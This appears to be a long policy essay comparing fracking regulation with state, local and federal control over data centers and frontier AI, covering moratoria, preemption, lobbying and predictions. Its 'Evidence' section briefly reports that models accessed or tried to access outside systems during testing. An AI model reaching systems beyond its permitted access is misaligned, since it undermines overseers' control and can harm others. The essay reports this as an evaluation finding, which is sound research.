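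The $156 billion figure covers calendar year 2025 and counts only projects with publicly disclosed values, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, which also gives the total as $152 billion. The earlier, smaller figure is for a different period that overlaps 2025 by three months, so it cannot be added to the $156 billion. It is also out of date, although McGuireWoods was still using it in August 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* has since reported about $130 billion for a single quarter.

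| Period | Investment blocked or delayed |
|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | at least $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | about $130 billion |

None of these totals measures investment the country lost. One Arizona project accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion in the "blocked" category, and its developer withdrew it but announced a similar project nearby three months later. A single project in Prince William County, Virginia, made up more than half of the "delayed" category. Data Center Watch itself warns that power supply, regulation and market conditions also delay projects.

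SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, checked individual projects. It found about 21 gigawatts (21,000 megawatts) of planned capacity in areas with pauses, but expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or would not need the affected approval until after the pause. The estimate leaves out a statewide permit freeze in Texas, but it is better evidence of how much local pauses slow construction than the dollar totals, which count a project's full value however short the delay.

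### States that stop their towns

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, which took effect in July 2025, expressly preempts an entire field of local regulation. Counties and cities may not enforce any ordinance that limits the "creation, development, or operation" of certain large data centers once the state has certified them, including rules on zoning, building permits, inspections, noise and lighting. The legislature justified the law partly by competition with China, according to The Regulatory Review.

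West Virginia's law goes further than Texas's drilling law, which let cities keep reasonable rules on noise and lights. The state building code still applies, but West Virginia did not replace local rules on noise, water and the environment with comprehensive state standards. Bommarito calls this "vacuum preemption". The law drew protests from residents and local officials, and by late 2025 some legislators were planning bills to restore local control. As of April 2026, no other state had enacted full preemption for data centers.

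A state can also prevent local pauses without passing a new law. Under Dillon's Rule, Virginia's local governments have only the powers that the legislature gives them. In *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975), the Virginia Supreme Court struck down a county's emergency pause on new development plans because no statute authorized it. Two years later, in *Matthews v. Board of Zoning Appeals of Greene County*, it rejected another county's interim zoning as arbitrary. Loudoun County, the world's largest data center market, therefore concluded that it could not pause applications. It spent more than a year amending its zoning to require special approval for each new data center.

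Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to adopt a pause on data centers after hearing that they might lack the authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

New Jersey's legislature has banned nearly all local pauses on development. One exception allows a pause of up to six months if a health professional certifies in writing that there is a clear and imminent danger. In 2022 a state appeals court applied the ban to a town that had improperly refused sewer capacity to a developer, treating the refusal as a de facto pause. Pennsylvania's towns cannot adopt blanket pauses either. But McGuireWoods reports that under a new state law, developers need the local government's consent before getting state permits, so a town may still be able to stop a particular project.

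Other states have narrower laws. Some require towns to process permits faster or limit the grounds for refusing them. At least five have restricted local rules on cryptocurrency mining, which also uses buildings full of noisy computers. Arkansas, one of them, restored some local power in 2024 after residents complained about noise, but a federal court blocked the changes.

South Dakota did the opposite of West Virginia. Its legislature considered a statewide pause in 2026 but instead passed a law that stops the state from limiting local authority to regulate or ban data centers. The law protects towns from state agencies, but a later legislature could repeal it.

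### States that stop developers

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order imposing the first statewide pause on large data centers. The pause applies to facilities that draw at least 50 megawatts and can last up to a year while the state writes rules (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul did not need a new statute because the order tells state agencies to stop issuing certain environmental permits. A project that needs one of those permits cannot go ahead even if its town approves. The order does not require any town to accept a data center once the pause ends.

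New York's legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June, with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts. Maine's legislature had already passed a bill to pause data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a project under way at a former paper mill in Jay. Unlike Hochul's order, the Maine bill would have put the pause in statute, so a later governor could not have ended it alone.

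The Texas freeze could matter more than either. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the state's power grid, and in September the state froze environmental permits for data centers. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) write that Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. They call a prolonged freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027.

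State legislatures have also become less generous to data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts 47 data center measures that legislatures adopted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine reduced incentives, and only two increased them.

### Whether federal preemption would reach data centers

The main federal proposals would leave data center siting to states and towns. President Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal AI law that would not preempt state laws on data centers. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting by AI developers, so a limit on generator noise falls outside it. But the clause could well apply if a state refused to permit a data center unless the owner published a safety plan for the models trained there.

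The order is less clear about whether its plan to withhold grants from states with "onerous" AI laws covers data center laws. According to The Regulatory Review, the Center for American Progress noted that this part of the order contains no exemption for them. A state could argue that a building permit rule is not an AI law, but it might have to make that argument after losing the money.

Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley sees the main constraint on construction as an accumulation of local decisions "that federal policy cannot reach". Current federal policy doesn't reach them, but Congress could change that. In 1996 it limited local control over where cell towers go, and its power over interstate commerce would probably support a similar law for data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any federal data center law explicitly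 allow states and towns to set stricter rules.

### Comparisons with fracking

Commentators have mostly compared fracking and AI as problems of public opinion. The Financial Times' *Is AI the new fracking?* credits the question to Strategas, an investment research firm, and answers yes, because local worries about health, the environment or household bills slowed both industries' national ambitions. The column advises technology companies to promote the benefits of data centers, as energy companies once promoted cheap gas and jobs, and to share those benefits by paying for grid upgrades and retraining workers. It also suggests that the public may eventually need a "data dividend".

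The column quotes Strategas's estimate that American oil production would be a third of its current level if the energy industry's publicity campaigns had failed. This is hard to believe, because so much of the country's crude now comes from shale that the estimate amounts to assuming there would have been almost no fracking without the campaigns. In Denton, the industry's campaign failed, but the legislature overrode the voters.

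In August 2026, Axios concluded more cautiously from Denton and Colorado that a project's terms, the company's credibility and whether residents feel heard can matter more than good talking points. It also cited Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who opposed expanding fracking fell from 60% in 2020 to 51% in 2025, so the industry grew without winning majority support.

Both articles are about getting things built. Their advice is useful to a company that wants to put up a data center but has little bearing on whether a state should be able to require safety audits of AI models.

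### What a ban can change

A local ban can keep a data center out of a particular town, and the threat of one can win concessions on noise or water, but a ban has less effect on the national supply of computing capacity. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), an opinion article from Truth on the Market, argues that a banned facility goes elsewhere. The Arizona project fits that description. The argument is weaker when large states stop issuing permits at the same time, because developers then have fewer places to go. Even then, Barkin and colleagues expected little effect on capacity due in 2027, since about three quarters of it in the 20 leading states was already under construction, though most of the capacity planned for 2028 was not.

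Fewer data centers could delay the training of larger models, but zoning rules do not require developers to test for particular dangers or report incidents. A company that cannot build in Monterey Park can train the same model in another city with the same safeguards, if any. A fracking ban, by contrast, stopped the activity that worried residents, at least inside the town.

Some people who campaign against data centers are mainly worried about AI itself. Bernard found that this concern was almost absent from state bills, which deal with power, water and land. But a bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause data center construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers. The pause would give companies a reason to support those laws, but the laws would still have to set the rules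 for training and testing models.

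## Where the fracking comparison holds and what it predicts

Fracking is a better guide to how governments fight over a technology than to which of them should regulate frontier models. Most of the harm from a well falls nearby, but developers sell the same model across the country, and a serious failure could hurt people anywhere.

### Which level should regulate

Fu and Phillips-Robins summarize the usual economic theory that each problem should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Local officials know local conditions, and different places can try different rules. A central government does better when companies gain a lot from operating on a national scale, or when the work needs experts too scarce to spread across fifty agencies.

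The condition about full effects is the hardest to meet. Suppose a yearly audit costs an AI developer $30 million and reduces expected harm across the country by $100 million. The audit is worth having, but a state with a tenth of the country's people gets only $10 million of the benefit, so its legislators may reject the audit if the developer and its owners live there. If the developer and its owners live elsewhere, legislators may require audits that aren't worth their cost. A $30 million audit that prevents only $20 million of harm nationwide would still give the state's residents $2 million in benefits at no cost to them.

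In his defense of state fracking rules, Spence considered four common reasons for federal regulation: harm that crosses state lines, a "race to the bottom" in which states weaken their rules to attract industry, savings from uniform rules, and a national interest in developing a resource. He found that most of fracking's harms were local and that existing federal laws could deal with the rest. He also saw no race to the bottom, because shale states were not competing for a limited pool of investment. Gas left under New York will still be there in twenty years. He thought no national interest justified a comprehensive federal system while researchers were still studying the effects.

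Michael Burger, another law professor, replied in *Fracking and Federalism Choice* (2013) that Congress had already settled the question. Fracking would fall under federal environmental law if not for exemptions that he considered outdated and poorly justified. He also objected to judging the harms separately, because drilling was spreading so fast that many local effects could add up to a national problem. In *The (Re)Federalization of Fracking Regulation* (2013), he argued that federal regulation would not have ended state experiments, because the Safe Drinking Water Act sets no ceiling on state rules.

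Later research mostly supports Spence on where the harm falls. The effects on birth weight faded within a few kilometers of a well. But his argument is stronger against a federal ceiling than against the floor Burger wanted. A floor would have left states free to go further, and it could have required water tests before drilling. It would also have limited the damage where a state regulator was too close to the industry. *Fractured, Fragmented Federalism* (2013) describes the states as apparently vulnerable to such capture by energy companies.

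### Wells and models compared

| Criterion | Fracked wells | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Where harm falls | Mostly near the well; methane is the main exception | Potentially anywhere |
| Reach of one state's rule | Wells in that state | Possibly a developer's practice nationwide |
| Value of local knowledge | High: rock, water and disposal sites differ | Low for training a model, high for many of its uses |
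| Existing expertise | State agencies with decades of experience | Mostly in companies; some in federal agencies |
| Public revenue | Large in producing states | Little tied to where a model causes harm |

By Spence's first test, frontier models call for a larger federal role than wells do. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims may live far from the state that regulates its developer, so a state that ignores the danger also puts people elsewhere at risk.

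One state's AI rules can also affect other states. New York's fracking ban did not stop anyone from drilling in Pennsylvania, but an AI developer may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, calls this the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025) that developers cannot afford fifty training runs, each of which may take months. One state's training rule would therefore change the model everyone gets. He contrasted this with the California pork law that the Supreme Court upheld, which he said did not change the product itself: "a pig is a pig". He wanted Congress to govern how companies develop frontier models and states to govern how people use them.

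Frazier's argument applies well to rules that would force a company to retrain its model. It is much weaker for the three state frontier laws, which mainly require disclosure. A Texan can read a safety framework that California made a company publish, and the model in Texas stays the same unless the company decides to improve it. A disclosure rule in one state can therefore benefit other states while burdening them little.

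Local knowledge matters less for regulating AI models than for regulating wells. In a resolution that Burger quotes, the American Legislative Exchange Council defended state control of fracking on the grounds that oil and gas reservoirs vary so much that state agencies are best placed to regulate them. AI models don't vary by location in this way. State officials know more than federal ones about their own schools, courts and insurers, which is a good reason to let them regulate AI there. But testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon requires scarce specialists and sometimes classified information, and the federal government is better placed to provide both.

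State finances also influenced the two debates differently. Producing states earn revenue from drilling, and Alaska, New Mexico, North Dakota and Wyoming save part of theirs in permanent funds, according to an essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. New York and Illinois have no comparable stake in frontier models, so regulating them puts little state revenue at risk. California has more to lose because several leading developers are based there, yet it passed the first frontier law.

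Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a national wealth fund that would share AI profits with the public. If Congress created one, the federal government would have a stake in AI much like the one Texas has in oil, and a similar reason to regulate the industry lightly.

### Why the two industries chose different regulators

Oil companies generally preferred state rules to federal ones. Two of their trade groups joined Wyoming and Colorado in suing over the federal fracking rule for public land, as the list of parties in IPAA's *Industry Petitioners-Appellees’ Response Brief* (2016) shows. Many AI companies have instead preferred federal rules to state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

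Both industries can defend these preferences on principle. Geology varies from state to state, and state oil agencies know it well, whereas an AI developer sells the same model everywhere. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* adds that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors.

But self-interest also explains both preferences. Federal fracking rules under the Safe Drinking Water Act would have been a floor, so drillers would have had to follow them in addition to any state rules. AI companies have asked for federal rules that would replace state ones. Each industry favored the arrangement that would leave it with fewer rules. Oil companies did not defend local control on principle, since they sued Longmont and Fort Collins and complained about a patchwork of city rules in Texas,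 much as AI companies now complain about state rules.

Cumming (2021) argued in *The Feud Is Getting Old* that oil companies had misjudged their own interests. A federal minimum standard might have reassured the public, slowed the spread of strict state laws and reduced the number of lawsuits over local bans. Cumming pointed to technology companies, which began lobbying for a federal privacy law after California started to pass its own. The comparison is imperfect because those companies wanted to displace California's law, whereas a federal minimum for fracking would have left New York's ban in place. Still, some oil companies came to value federal rules, and in 2019 Shell and others opposed the Trump administration's plan to loosen methane limits.

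A company that mainly wants uniform rules should accept a strict federal law, while one that mainly wants to avoid regulation should support only a weak one. OpenAI's record on this test is mixed. When Congress stalled, the company turned to the states. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wanted several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard, according to a Politico report reposted by Encode (2026), an AI policy group. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the company has since hired more staff for this campaign, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI apparently cares more about having similar rules than about which government writes them.

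In September 2026 OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including safety evaluations before a model's release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that large developers already do most of what OpenAI proposed, while a smaller rival might have to build a new department. It adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

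AI companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the 2025 moratorium, and in June 2026 the company proposed letting the federal government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. OpenAI's proposal that month would have required federal tests but given the testers no power to stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Whether a company accepts that power is better evidence of its motives than whether it prefers federal to state regulation.

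### Five predictions

The fracking record suggests five predictions about AI. Each depends on a condition, and events could prove each one wrong.

| Prediction | Condition | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions persist | Congress writes the exemption into a statute without an end date | Congress repeals such an exemption for AI within ten years |
| Higher governments displace outright bans before operating rules | The ban would stop an activity that the higher government wants | A higher government displaces operating rules but leaves such a ban in force |
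| Displaced governments regain power after elections | Their allies win both chambers and the presidency or governorship | Those allies leave the preemption in place for a full term |
| Disclosure spreads before standards | The harm is uncertain and much of the industry accepts disclosure | More states limit the risk from frontier models than require disclosure about it |
| Evidence arrives after deployment | Nobody has to measure the harm first | Independent tests regularly decide whether a model may be released |

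**Exemptions.** This prediction is still untested for AI. The fracking exemption survived two periods when Democrats held Congress and the presidency, partly because its opponents had to pass a bill while its defenders only had to block one. Congress has given AI developers no comparable exemption, and the Senate rejected the moratorium. Congress has also passed no AI safety law, but that is weak evidence because it often fails to regulate technology. Weinberg points out in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that it has never passed a general privacy law.

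Colorado dropped an exemption for small businesses when it replaced its AI law in 2026, but the old law had never taken effect, so no business had come to depend on the exemption. An end date would also change the politics, because the industry would have needed a new law to keep its protection once the three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft expired.

The prediction about **bans** has the weakest support. Even the fracking record is mixed. Texas overrode a ban but left cities some control over noise and traffic, while New York's statute displaced local operating rules and left zoning bans alone. West Virginia overrode local limits on data centers and local noise rules at the same time. The FRONTIER Act could come close to falsifying the prediction, because it would displace state disclosure rules but might spare a ban on releasing dangerous models.

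The difference probably comes from what the higher government wants. Texas wanted drilling to continue, so the ban was the main obstacle. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want companies to follow one set of safety duties, so they targeted the state laws most like their own bill. New York's own governor and legislature removed a proposed ban on risky releases from the state's RAISE Act.

Colorado's local governments regained some power over drilling after Democrats won full control of the state government in 2018. California's counties regained theirs without a change of party, and Texas's cities have not regained theirs. States still have their power over AI, so the 2026 elections could not restore it but may have made its loss less likely. One sign of that is Representative Trahan's switch in November to supporting a federal floor.

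The predictions about exemptions and elections would conflict if Congress preempted state AI laws and put only weak duties in their place. Such a law would work much like an exemption, which tends to last, but it would also take power from states, whose legislators and attorneys general could campaign to get it back. Many of them have already lobbied against preemption. The fracking exemption took power only from the Environmental Protection Agency, which cannot campaign for its return. A preemptive AI law would therefore probably be less secure than the fracking exemption, although a presidential veto or a Senate minority could block its repeal for years.

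**Disclosure.** The evidence for this prediction is good, but only for rules on developing models. The three frontier laws consist mostly of disclosure, and Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with notice and documentation. For particular uses of AI, states often imposed bans without first requiring disclosure. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that in 2024 alone, 22 states outlawed using AI to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images. Legislators could conclude that these images were harmful without years of company reports.

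Standards for frontier models may also follow disclosure sooner than they did in fracking. In 2026 OpenAI backed four California bills, including ones on independent evaluation and auditor standards, and Governor Newsom signed two of them in September, according to The Next Web. In fracking, private groups supplied some of the missing standards. Leiter (2015), in *Fracking, Federalism, and Private Governance*, describes a center that set performance standards for drillers and offered to certify those that met them. Leiter warned that competing private standards could make it harder to agree on a federal minimum, and the same could happen if AI auditors develop different tests.

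**Evidence.** Fracking companies had drilled hundreds of thousands of wells before the main health studies appeared. Evidence about harm from frontier models is also arriving late, since California does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. But developers can learn some things about a model before they release it, whereas drillers could not have discovered an effect on birth weight by testing a well before using it. For example, The Next Web reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing.

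These tests do not yet show whether a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to measure several of the most serious risks, including loss of control. OpenAI's proposal would also let a company release its model if the federal testers missed their deadline, so some of the evidence could arrive after the release.

### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fracking is only one case, and an unusual one, because Congress removed a federal rule without displacing state ones. With other technologies, Congress has usually replaced the state laws it preempted with a federal rule, and Fu and Phillips-Robins found that it rarely preempts a whole field. Congress is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can make a deal with companies that fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. The best time for such a deal is after state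 laws have begun to conflict but before they are well established.

The 2025 moratorium broke with this pattern by offering no federal rules, and it failed. The FRONTIER Act fits the pattern better because it is bipartisan and imposes federal duties, but Congress has not passed it, perhaps partly because the state frontier laws are so similar that companies have less need for a single national standard. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that this similarity will also make a national standard easier to write.

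A federal law can also be weaker than the state law it replaces. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labeling rules and set a far weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that experts broadly saw no additional risk in these foods, so the weaker standard may have done consumers little harm. Experts have not reached similar agreement that frontier models are safe.

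### National rules now or state variation

The case for acting nationally now is strongest for frontier model development. The models' harms can cross state lines, the market is national, and federal agencies can hire specialists that most states cannot. The lack of groundwater tests from before fracking is a reason to act early. Congress could require every frontier developer to run comparable tests and report the results before its models come into wide use.

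Supporters of national rules also warn of economic harm from state laws. The R Street Institute cites an estimate that Colorado's 2024 AI law could leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. That forecast is for a broad law that never took effect, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the frontier laws. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that the cost of complying with a law like California's is a "rounding error" for the few companies it covers.

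One argument for state variation is that a national regulator can fail everywhere at once. Domenic Powell, in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, writes that before the 2008 financial crisis a federal bank regulator stopped states from enforcing their consumer protection laws against national banks. Illinois's attorney general later said the regulator had itself been lax about protecting consumers. After the crisis, Congress limited the regulator's power to preempt state law.

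Powell also thinks Congress can learn what people want from state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed away from a compromise on the 2025 moratorium partly because her state had passed a law to protect artists' voices and likenesses from unauthorized copying. Weinberg adds that several governments working at once will come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wants Congress to set minimum standards for risks such as threats to national security and let states go further.

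Researchers can learn from the Illinois audits whether the state finds competent auditors, what those auditors discover, and how much they cost, all of which is useful to anyone writing a national rule. But comparing states will not show whether the audits make models safer, because every state gets the same models.

Central control can also hurt the industry it is meant to help. *Fracking and Federalism* (Powers, 2011) warned that if New York regulated fracking with little local input, the result could be weak protection and enough public opposition to curtail production. Three years later the state announced its ban. According to *Anticipatory Regulation* (Aczel, Heap and colleagues, 2022), Britain's national government promoted fracking under laws meant for conventional drilling, which proved inadequate when fracking caused earthquakes. The paper also found that the government gave local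 communities too little say, and protests followed.

When preemption takes effect may matter as much as which level of government regulates. Congress could preempt state laws in a day, but the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to take years to build reliable tests and train enough assessors. If preemption came first, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could work. Congress could still pass a national law early, but state laws may need to stay in force until federal evaluators have shown they can do the job, not just until the federal duties begin.
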